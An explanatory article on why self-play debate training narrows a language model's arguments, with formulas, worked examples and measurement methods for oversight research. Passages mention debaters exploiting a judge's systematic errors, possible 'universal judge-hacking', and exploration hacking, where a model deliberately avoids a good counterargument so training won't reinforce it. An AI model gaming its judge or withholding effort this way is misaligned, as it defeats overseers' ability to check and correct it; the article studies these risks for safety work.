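# Mode collapse in debating language models: why self-play narrows the arguments and how to keep them varied

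## How language models are trained to debate, and what mode collapse means

In debate training, two language models argue a question before a judge, and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward. The method is meant for oversight, since a person or weaker model that could not check a hard answer alone may still be able to follow two strong debaters arguing over it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea when language models were still too weak to try it, and researchers have since trained debaters on reading comprehension and mathematics. During such training, a model can develop mode collapse, which means its outputs narrow to a few types although other good ones exist. A debater with mode collapse relies on the handful of arguments that win most often, and may never try a rarer argument that would have exposed a false claim.

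In an invented example, two models debate a competition mathematics problem before a judge, a smaller model that cannot solve the problem reliably. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic replies that the move from the third line to the fourth has no justification. The judge finds no justification in the fourth line and rules for the critic. The next problem is in geometry, and the same complaint wins again. Each win makes the complaint more likely next time, until the critic opens with it almost regardless of what the proposer has written. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Its critic, trained at Google DeepMind, ended up with two main strategies, and the one that convinced the judge was pointing to skipped steps and unjustified claims. The steps really were missing, so a debater can become narrow without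 being dishonest.

### The game and its two formats

Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would require a definition of honesty that the training could apply, which nobody has, and two debaters with a shared interest could settle on a consistent set of lies.

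Copies of one model usually play both sides, an arrangement called self-play. This keeps the opponents evenly matched and makes the task harder as the model improves. The judge usually stays fixed. The reward measures win rate (how often a debater or an argument convinces the judge) rather than soundness (whether the argument is correct and relevant). When the more convincing argument is not the sounder one, training rewards judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors.

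In one common format, each debater receives an answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses this format with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defends the correct answer, and the other defends the wrong answer that human annotators marked as the best distractor. The debaters can read the story, which can be more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the passages the debaters quote. Hiding the story from the judge simulates the gap in ability between a future model and its overseer, because the debaters know more than the judge even if they do not reason better. The earlier *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* added a program that marks each quotation as verified or unverified,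 so that the judge can discount invented evidence.

Arnesen and colleagues have two debaters give opening speeches without seeing each other's, and then reply to each other. In a sample transcript, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character called Reba on building up a community. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The replies use different quotations but are the same in substance, so they belong to one argument type, a class of speeches that make the same case whatever their wording. One transcript is not enough to tell how often this happens.

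The other format starts from a proposal, as in the mathematics example. Kenton and colleagues have the proposer write a solution and the critic attack it, with an optional rebuttal. They sample the judge eight times. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. The critic therefore gets a higher reward when more votes go against the solution, even if the solution is right. The same model plays both roles, but they call for different arguments, and the arguments in one role can become narrow while those in the other stay varied.

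Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent.

### Three ways to optimise a debater

In best-of-N, researchers sample N speeches from the model, score them with the judge and keep the best. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the score was the judge's confidence in the debater's assigned answer, with a one-line placeholder in place of the opponent's speech. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so it can only pick from what the model already produces, and an argument that was rare before selection is just as rare when the model generates speeches for the next debate. Because it still optimises speeches for the judge's score, it is an imperfect guide to what training would do, and it takes less compute than training.

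Preference training changes the model, and it works on pairs of speeches. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Whenever the debater under training had to speak, they drew two speeches for the same side, played both branches on to the end of the debate, and took the judge's average confidence at the end of each branch as that speech's reward. With two turns this gives three pairs per debate. Standard DPO records only which speech did better. Their version kept the margin, and turned the rewards r₁ and r₂ into a target preference:

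P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 80 per cent confident and its rival 60 per cent, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

Training then adjusts the model until its implied preference matches the target. This preference depends on how far the probability of each speech has moved from its value in the reference model, which is the model before optimisation. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model's probabilities. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5. At that value, an exact fit to the pair above would raise the ratio of the better speech's probability to the worse one's to about 16 times its value in the reference model, so a 20-point difference in the judge's confidence can change the speeches' relative probabilities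 a good deal.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on new speeches at every step. The current model debates, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, and an update makes the speeches with higher rewards more likely. The updated model then plays the next debates. In the Anthropic runs, one side's reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the other side's was the negative of that difference. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of a debate at random, hold the earlier turns fixed and sample several independent speeches for that turn, so that the model learns by comparing replies to the same situation.

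Both methods train the model on speeches it has produced, so an argument type it never uses gets no reward, however well it would have done.

### What mode collapse means

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. They sometimes produce only a few convincing kinds of image instead of the full variety in their training data. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a version in reinforcement learning, where a language model settles on a narrow range of outputs that score well. Reward rises and each output looks good by itself, so no measure of single outputs reveals the loss of variety. Someone who reads ten debate transcripts for quality may find them all good and not notice that they make the same case.

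"Mode collapse" refers to three processes with different causes. The first is post-training, which happens before any debate begins. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, through imitation of good answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that post-training makes models better at solving problems but makes their outputs, taken together, less diverse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss across 13 models of the open Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. It found that the same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the training data, and that the loss came from the model's weights, not from the format of reasoning step by step before answering. None of these models had trained as debaters, but a debater usually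 starts from a model of this sort and so begins with the same reduced diversity.

Training the debater to win the judge's approval can then narrow its arguments further, as with the critic that always complains of a missing step. This narrowing is the main meaning of mode collapse in trained debaters. Inherited narrowness contributes to it, because if the model starts with few argument types, training has few to choose from.

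Cooperating models can also drift into agreement. In many systems called multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, aiming to improve the joint result. They may converge simply because each is influenced by what the others wrote. No judge rewards one model at another's expense, and the weights need not change. Preventing this kind of convergence would not by itself restore arguments that a trained debater has stopped producing.

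### Why debate needs the rare argument

The case for debate as oversight rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate the game with a choice of holiday, where one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument out of an enormous number of possible ones, and it can serve as evidence about the rest only if each debater has picked the best reply available. If Bali's defender never thinks of the expedited service, the judge chooses Alaska for a bad reason, and no one can tell this from the transcript.

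The formal version has the same dependence. In a debate with one claim and one reply, the proposer can win on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, if there is a claim x that the judge H accepts after every possible reply y. With more turns the pattern alternates further, and Irving and colleagues show that under optimal play a judge with only polynomial computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The guarantee depends on the words "every possible reply". A trained critic samples a few replies, so a win for the proposer shows only that the claim survives the replies this critic tends to make.

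Their own experiment came close to strong play because the game was small enough to search more thoroughly than anyone can search the space of possible speeches. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge. Each program searched 10,000 continuations per move. The judge was right on 88.9 per cent of images, against 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels.

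A small example shows how a false claim gets past the judge. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. The proposer writes that 50 are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3, so the total is 83. The right answer is 67, because 16 numbers are divisible by both and were counted twice. The critic makes its usual objection, that a step is missing. The judge sees that every step is written out and accepts 83. The critic could instead have given a refutation that even a weak judge could check. For the numbers from 1 to 6, the same method gives 5, but only 2, 3, 4 and 6 qualify. Current models would get this problem right, but the same thing can happen on harder ones.

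If the critic tests a small case in a share p of its critiques, the chance that at least one of N critiques contains the test is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight critiques of a solution, that chance is 57 per cent when p is one in ten and 0.8 per cent when p is one in a thousand. Over a training run of 10,000 such problems, with eight critiques each, a one-in-a-thousand argument would still turn up about 80 times, and training might pick it up if narrowing does not make it too rare first. If earlier rounds have pushed it down to one in a million, the chance that it appears even once in the whole run is about 8 per cent.

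The damage extends beyond the critic, because the proposer is rewarded for its error each time the judge accepts 83. Irving and colleagues expect users to take the debater's answer without running the debate, so there will be no critic to catch a mistake that was missed in training. Self-play does not prevent this by itself, since two copies of one model are equally strong but may well overlook the same things. Irving and colleagues also foresaw that debaters could lose the ability to refute lies through lack of practice. Once both have learned to be honest, they could forget how to point out lies and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying.

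Evidence is mixed on how often debaters supply useful refutations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained critics on code and logic. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1 (a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers), and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the proposer's opening alone, and when the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. Refutation seems to have mattered little in the trained debates of Arnesen and colleagues, either because the refutations were poor or because the judge did not use them. The judge was right in 77 per cent of debates, and in 75 per cent of cases when it instead read speeches for both answers by models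 that had not seen each other's arguments. It was also as accurate in debates with a single turn, which gave no chance to reply, as in debates with two.

Better theory removes only part of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the 2018 framework let the honest debater simulate an exponential number of computing steps. They design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, which makes the honest strategy computationally feasible, but training may still not find it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that it did not when they trained debaters on QuALITY under a later protocol whose guarantees assume near-best responses. Their models had about a billion parameters, so larger debaters may not fail in the same way.

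In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the assumption an explicit requirement. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. A narrow debater may instead be in a local equilibrium, where small changes do not help but a very different argument would. The safety case therefore also requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models are not missing large rewards from strategies they have not tried. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy, such as a good counterargument, so that training will not reinforce it. They treat getting stuck by accident as a separate objection and say that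 they have no good evidence against it. They call the missing guarantees a major gap.

One check Buhl and colleagues suggest is to hold the proposer fixed and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward does not fall much, they take this as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking. Mode collapse can undermine this check, because a critic that starts out narrow may again fail to find the missing refutation, making the proposer look safer than it is.

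## Why optimising against a judge narrows the arguments

A critic can lose a good refutation because the training objective favours more common arguments, the model never produces the refutation during training, the opponent never makes it necessary, or the judge has a lasting bias towards something else. These causes often act together, but they need different remedies. Most of the evidence about them comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and usually gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Debate training replaces the program with a judge and adds an opponent, so the results only partly apply to it.

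### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning of language models commonly maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Write π(y) for the probability that the debater produces speech y, π_ref(y) for its probability in the reference model, R(y) for its reward, and b for the weight of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the model's outputs would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. The solution is a known formula:

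π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/b) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives J(π) = b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π equals π*.

A hypothetical critic has four types of argument, and the judge and the proposer stay fixed. If all speeches of the same type have the same win rate, the formula applies to whole types.

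| Argument type | Win rate | Share in reference model | Share at b = 0.05 | Share at b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step is missing | 0.60 | 40% | 63% | 80% |
| The formula does not apply | 0.55 | 30% | 17% | 0.4% |
| A term is unclear | 0.50 | 20% | 4% | 0.002% |
| The method fails on a small case | 0.60 | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The small-case test wins as often as the missing-step complaint. It starts with a quarter of the complaint's share, and it still has a quarter at b = 0.05 and at b = 0.01. In general, the ratio between two speeches at the optimum is

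π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/b)

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and b drops out. A rare argument that earns the same reward as the favourite therefore stays as rare relative to it as it was in the reference model, however weak or strong the penalty. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR training stays largely within what the reference model already does often, because the optimum multiplies the reference probabilities. Those probabilities are already uneven, partly because human raters prefer typical text.

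The other two types become less common because their win rates are slightly lower. A deficit of five points cuts the formula objection's share from 30 per cent to 17 per cent at b = 0.05 and nearly removes it at b = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example. At b = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Debate is probably more exposed to this effect than RLVR, because the program that checks answers in RLVR gives all correct ones the same reward, while a judge seldom gives two arguments exactly the same score.

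The preference training that Arnesen and colleagues used on debaters has an optimum of the same form. Their γ of 7 and β of 0.5 correspond to b = 0.5/7, or about 0.07, with the judge's confidence as the reward. If training fitted every pair exactly, the four shares above would become about 57, 21, 7 and 14 per cent, a fairly mild narrowing.

Raising b keeps more variety, but it keeps weak arguments along with strong ones and makes it harder for a better but rare argument to overtake a common one. The small-case test needs a win rate b · ln 4 higher than the missing-step complaint's to become as common, which is about 7 percentage points at b = 0.05 and 1.4 at b = 0.01.

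*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. It studies a generator that plays against a model grading steps of reasoning, and proves that if the reference model gives every action a probability above zero, the optimum does too. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof holds, but a probability above zero can still be very small. At b = 0.01 the complaint about an unclear term has a share of about one in 55,000, so the critic will hardly ever make it.

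Others blame the direction of the penalty. The usual "reverse" KL mainly penalises the model for outputs that the reference model rarely gives, while "forward" KL penalises it for abandoning outputs that the reference model does give. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL makes a model seek a single peak, and proposes an approximation to forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting very simple shapes, such as one bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks if the objective has both. A forward penalty changes the form of the optimum, but two outputs with equal rewards still keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. By this reasoning, switching the penalty's direction does not by itself make a rare argument as likely as an equally good common one.

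### Why equally good arguments drift apart

If the optimum were the whole explanation, the small-case test would be safe, since its share doubles from 10 to 20 per cent as b falls. In practice equally good outputs can drift much further apart, because of how the updates work. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that maximises expected reward in very small steps. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p, they derive

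d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. In the example the average win rate at the start is 0.565, so the missing-step complaint and the small-case test both have an advantage of 0.035. Multiplying by their shares gives 0.014 for the complaint and 0.0035 for the test. The complaint gets four times the push because the model makes it four times as often, and the ratio between the two rises above four to one. The bigger ratio then gives the complaint a bigger push still.

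d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, apply the analysis to correct answers that all earn the same reward. In their idealised model, whichever correct solution starts out most likely ends up with all the probability. The reward itself does not favour this result, since once every answer is correct any mixture of correct answers scores the same.

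These results seem to conflict with the formula for the optimum, which keeps the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs at a fixed ratio. The formula includes a KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back towards its value in the reference model, while updates for reward alone push it away. Sinha and colleagues present the collapse as independent of regularisation, but their equation is for expected reward alone, and they accept elsewhere that a carefully tuned KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse.

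An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the pressure often does narrow a model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of the two answers. Both groups of researchers respond by changing the reward, which comes later in the debate trainer's list of options.

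### Arguments that never appear in a sample

The equations above assume that every argument contributes to training in proportion to its probability, but real training uses only a few samples. Many current methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draw a group of outputs for the same prompt and compare each output's reward with the group's average. Kenton and colleagues' debate training works in a similar way. An argument with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one speech is absent from 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent, of groups of eight, and gets no reward there.

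An argument can also lose probability when it is absent from the sampled group. Probabilities sum to one, so when training raises those of the winning arguments in the group, others must fall. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of correct answers outside the sample falls.

A group in which all rewards are the same has no above-average output, so GRPO makes no update from it. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group of size N does produce an update but misses a rare good answer. If μ is the chance that an output succeeds, and τ is the chance that it succeeds in the rare way, the probability is

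(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that a group misses the rare answer. The other two remove the groups that miss it and contain only successes or only failures. The results below use μ = 0.6 and τ = 0.01.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 256 | 8% |

Groups of two often produce no update, which leaves the probability of the rare answer unchanged. Groups of 256 usually include the rare answer. With these numbers, eight is the worst group size. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and compared groups of eight with groups of two on competition problems. The model trained with groups of eight did better when it had one attempt at each problem, but solved fewer problems when it had 256 attempts at each.

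The protection that small groups provide would mostly disappear in debate. A judge that returns a confidence or a share of votes will usually score two speeches at least slightly differently, so nearly every group produces an update. If an argument appears in 1 per cent of speeches and each group has two speeches, the chance that a group produces an update without containing that argument would be close to 98 per cent.

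Larger groups of samples help only if the argument is still common enough to appear in them. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a simple task in which a model must press coloured buttons in the right order. When the order was green, blue, red, the untrained model succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and GRPO with groups of 16 attempts raised this to 100 per cent within eight updates. With the order changed to red, red, green, even groups of 256 contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero.

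d'Aliberti and colleagues found the same obstacle in models that had already narrowed. Their benchmark has five kinds of task with several correct solutions, and a program that identifies which solution a model has found. In 14 of 15 comparisons, training reduced the variety of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B. On programming tasks, the number of problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. The researchers then tried spending 50 per cent more on sampling in ordinary training. With groups of 16, two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions 0.4 per cent of the time. Groups of 24 raised this to 0.8 per cent, and longer training to 1.3 per cent.

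According to their analysis, the loss is hard to reverse because, as a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing in a group and the expected size of the update to its probability both shrink towards zero. A debater faces a similar risk when its eight speeches all make the same case. The differences in their scores then come from wording and noise in the judge, so the update carries no information about other cases the debater could have made. Standard GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so scores of 0.50 and 0.52 can change the model as much as scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

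### Falling entropy

Researchers can track a model's narrowing by measuring its entropy, the average uncertainty in its choice of the next token. Entropy is zero when the model always picks the same token in the same context. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy often drops rapidly in this kind of training.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers 11 open models and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73 per cent in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and by then the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the relation that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs as

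R = −a · exp(H) + c

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and c are constants for the fit. As entropy approaches zero, performance approaches c − a and has no further to go. On this account the model buys its improvement with entropy and eventually runs out.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, so trading one for the other may not be necessary. The relationship between the two varied considerably across tasks. The paper attributes the loss of entropy mainly to training that raises the probabilities of tokens in outputs that scored above average. This fits the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which common outputs become more common when they succeed.

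None of these studies trained debaters, and token entropy is only a rough guide to the range of arguments. A critic that always complains of a missing step can have high entropy if it varies the wording, while one that chooses between several good arguments at the start can still have low entropy within each speech. A sharp early fall in entropy is a reason to read the speeches, but it doesn't show whether any type of argument has disappeared.

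### When the opponent is learning too

So far we have assumed that each argument has a fixed win rate. In self-play, an argument's win rate depends on what the opponent says, and the opponent changes with every update. Whether variety survives depends on which arguments beat which.

Suppose two debaters argue about a short story, and each can quote the text, explain a character's motive, or attack the other side's reading. In this invented table, each number is the win rate of the argument on the left against the argument at the top.

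| | Quote | Motive | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Motive | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Attack | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Quoting is the best choice against every opponent, so at equilibrium both debaters always quote. A table like this, in which the arguments have a clear order of strength, is called transitive. Self-play collapses onto quoting here because quoting is the optimal strategy, and a debater that kept using the other two argument types would lose more often.

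With different numbers the arguments beat one another in a circle.

| | Quote | Motive | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Motive | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Attack | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Suppose a quotation beats a claim about motive, a claim about motive beats an attack, and an attack beats a quotation. At equilibrium, each debater uses each argument a third of the time, but self-play may not reach it. If the current model always quotes, the best reply is to attack. Once the model always attacks, the best reply is a claim about motive, and the best reply to that is a quotation. Each version of the model is narrow, and training cycles through the three arguments without reaching the equilibrium mix. Smaller updates reduce the swings, but in simple models of learning, play can still cycle.

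The cycle can also stall. If the model has quoted for so long that it rarely attacks, a group of eight speeches will probably contain no attack, so training cannot reinforce the reply that would restart the cycle. The debater then looks stable, even though an opponent using the missing argument would beat it.

Exploitability measures this weakness. It is how much a newly trained opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. In a symmetric game like this one, where equal players each win half the time, the exploitability of a strategy s is

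E(s) = max over arguments j of w(j, s) − 0.5

where w(j, s) is the win rate of argument j against s. In the circular table, a debater that always quotes has an exploitability of 0.20, because an opponent that always attacks wins 70 per cent of debates. A debater that quotes half the time, explains motive 30 per cent of the time and attacks 20 per cent of the time has an exploitability of only 0.04. The even mixture has none, and neither does the debater that always quotes in the transitive table. A narrow debater can therefore be hard to beat or easy to beat, depending on the game.

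Proposers and critics have unequal roles, so the comparison is with what the opponent would earn at equilibrium or, in practice, with what the current opponent earns. As a check, Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further against a fixed proposer, which gives a lower bound on the proposer's exploitability.

Researchers have largely not measured whether debate is closer to the transitive table or the circular one. This would require sorting speeches into argument types, setting the types against one another before the same judge, and looking for circles. The indirect evidence leans towards the transitive case, at least with current judges. A judge that scores each speech separately and picks the higher score ranks speeches in a fixed order of strength, so no circle can form. Arnesen and colleagues' judge came close to this, since it gained little from the debaters' replies.

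Another sign comes from Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used best-of-N to imitate debate training without changing any weights. It tested proposers on 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic often improved the proposer's accuracy, but choosing the critic's strongest critique out of ten made no clear further difference. If each new attack by the critic had forced the proposer to find a new defence, stronger critiques should have made more difference. The estimates were noisy, though, and the group says that harder questions or more optimisation of the proposer might reveal an effect.

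A transitive table of average win rates may not show what a critic loses by dropping the argument with the lower average. Suppose the missing-step complaint wins 60 per cent of the time on every problem, while the small-case test wins 90 per cent of the time on a tenth of problems and 20 per cent on the rest. The test averages 27 per cent, so the complaint looks better in the table. But a critic that chose the right argument for each problem would win 63 per cent of the time, and its extra wins would come on the problems where a small case exposes the error. Training rewards that choice only if the critic still tries the test on those problems.

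### A fixed judge and a single set of weights

A judge's random errors average out over many debates and mostly slow learning down, but a systematic error adds the same bonus to an argument type every time, and the exponential in the KL formula amplifies that bonus. In the four-argument example, suppose the judge overrates the objection that a formula does not apply, which raises its win rate by ten points, from 0.55 to 0.65. At b = 0.01, its share rises from 0.4 per cent to about 99 per cent, even though the arguments themselves have not changed.

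The bias affects selection as well as training. In best-of-N, the chance of choosing the speech with rank k in a pool of N, where rank N is the judge's favourite, is (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ after n draws. In a pool of 50, the favourite has a 2 per cent chance with one draw, 18 per cent with ten and 33 per cent with 20. As n grows, that chance approaches 100 per cent, whether or not the judge is right about the speech.

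Arcadia Alignment found that using best-of-N to select proposals by the judge's score alone on programming questions raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect. Best-of-N starts afresh on every question, so it cannot show whether a debater would learn one trick that works on all of them. The group suspects that reinforcement learning could select for such "universal judge-hacking" behaviours. A fixed judge makes this easier, because a trick that works early in training will keep working throughout.

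Sharing weights between roles may narrow the arguments further. When one model plays both proposer and critic, an update for one role can change how it behaves in the other. If the critic stops testing small cases, the proposer may also become less likely to consider them.

This account of shared weights is plausible but largely untested. The roles have different prompts, and a model can behave very differently under each, so little might carry over from one role to the other. Sharing weights might also help, because practice at criticism could teach the proposer which errors to avoid.

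### Telling the causes apart in a training run

Each cause leaves a different trace, and someone training a debater can look for it before choosing a remedy.

| Cause | What to look for | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum under the KL penalty | Shares settle, and equally successful arguments keep their reference ratio | A different penalty weight or a different reward |
| Feedback from frequent arguments | The ratio between equally successful arguments keeps growing | A reward that offsets how common an argument is |
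| Missing samples | The model never produces an argument that wins when someone supplies it | Prompts for rare arguments, or stored examples of them |
| Circular payoffs | The dominant argument changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, and old versions beat new ones | A pool of earlier opponents |
| Judge bias | A different judge makes a different argument dominant | A better judge or different debate rules |
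| Shared weights | Both roles lose the same arguments, and a separately trained opponent still has them | Separate weights for the two roles |

A quick test is to write the missing argument by hand and insert it into a set of saved debates. If it wins more often than the debater's usual argument, the judge rewards it, and the problem is in sampling or in the updates. If it is sound but still loses, more exploration will not help, because training would remove it again.

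Repeating the training takes more compute but separates causes that look alike in a single run. If runs with the same judge and different random seeds end on different arguments, early luck and feedback are the likely reasons. If they all end on the same one, either the judge or the reference model favours it, and changing each in turn shows which. Outside debate, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that pooling the answers of two independent models covered more correct solutions than either model did alone, because the models had narrowed onto different ones. Debaters that start from the same reference model and train against the same judge are less likely to differ.

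## Measuring the range of arguments and judging whether its loss does harm

The usual training logs do not show whether a debater is using fewer different arguments. Reward, speech length and token entropy can all stay level while a critic stops using one objection after another. Kenton and colleagues tracked reward, accuracy and the judge's performance, but they learned of their critic's two strategies from a partly automated reading of its critiques. The closest thing to a ready-made procedure for counting arguments comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compares essays by people and by language models on the same public controversies. The procedure needs only small changes to work on debate speeches.

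### From speeches to argument types

The trainer fixes a set of questions before training starts and uses it at every checkpoint. For each question and each side, the debater produces perhaps 20 speeches, always with the same prompt and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are). For critiques and replies, the earlier turns must also stay the same. Otherwise, a critic from a later checkpoint would be responding to proposals with different errors, and its critiques would change for reasons unrelated to narrowing.

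A separate language model then summarizes the main argument of each speech in one sentence. It compares every pair of sentences from the same question and side, and labels each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues count equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs as matches, and speeches that match belong to one argument type.

Labelling pairs of speeches costs little if each checkpoint is analysed separately. With 50 questions and 20 speeches on each of the two sides, comparing speeches on the same side of the same question gives 19,000 pairs per checkpoint, or 190,000 over ten checkpoints. Kim and colleagues paid about $300 to label 294,765 pairs. Finding out which arguments have disappeared requires comparing speeches across checkpoints, which would take about two million pairs. Comparing each new speech with one example of every type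 of argument found so far would cost less.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand to check the model's labels. The model agreed with each of them 93 per cent of the time on whether a pair matched, but only 69 and 63 per cent of the time on the exact label. The researchers agreed with each other at about the same rates, 90 per cent on matches and 72 per cent on exact labels. Corrected for chance, their agreement was κ = 0.80 on matches and 0.61 on exact labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The distinction between matching and non-matching pairs is therefore reliable enough to use, at least for opinion essays, but the four-way labels are doubtful. Critiques of mathematics could be easier or harder to label, so a trainer should check a hundred pairs from their own debates.

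Early in the labelling, the model overrated the similarity of arguments that shared a broad goal but proposed different means. This error is likely to recur in debate because every critique aims to show that the solution is wrong. A careless labeller could therefore make a varied critic look narrow.

Matches are also not always transitive. When the model labelled A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, it labelled A equivalent to C only 67 per cent of the time, although it never labelled them different. Grouping all arguments linked by a chain of matches can therefore put two distinct arguments into one type. Running the analysis twice, once counting only "equivalent" as a match and once counting both labels, shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match.

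### Entropy and the unique rate

Once speeches have types, the simplest summary is the entropy of the types' shares p:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of types, which is how many equally common types would have the same entropy. The critic in the earlier example starts with four arguments at shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, an effective number of 3.6. This falls to 2.8 at the optimum for b = 0.05 and to 1.7 at the optimum for b = 0.01.

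Entropy falls noticeably when a favourite argument becomes more common, but it barely changes when a rare one disappears. If a type with a share of one in a thousand vanishes, the effective number falls by less than 1 per cent, even if that type was the only refutation of some false claim. Small samples also often miss rare arguments. An argument that the debater makes 1 per cent of the time is absent from 37 per cent of samples of 100 speeches, and it takes 299 speeches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If a rare type is missing from one checkpoint's sample, the debater may still be using it.

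Kim and colleagues use a different measure, the unique rate. It is the expected share of arguments that have no match in a random sample of m. For a group G of arguments, in which argument i matches dᵢ others,

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) · Σᵢ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

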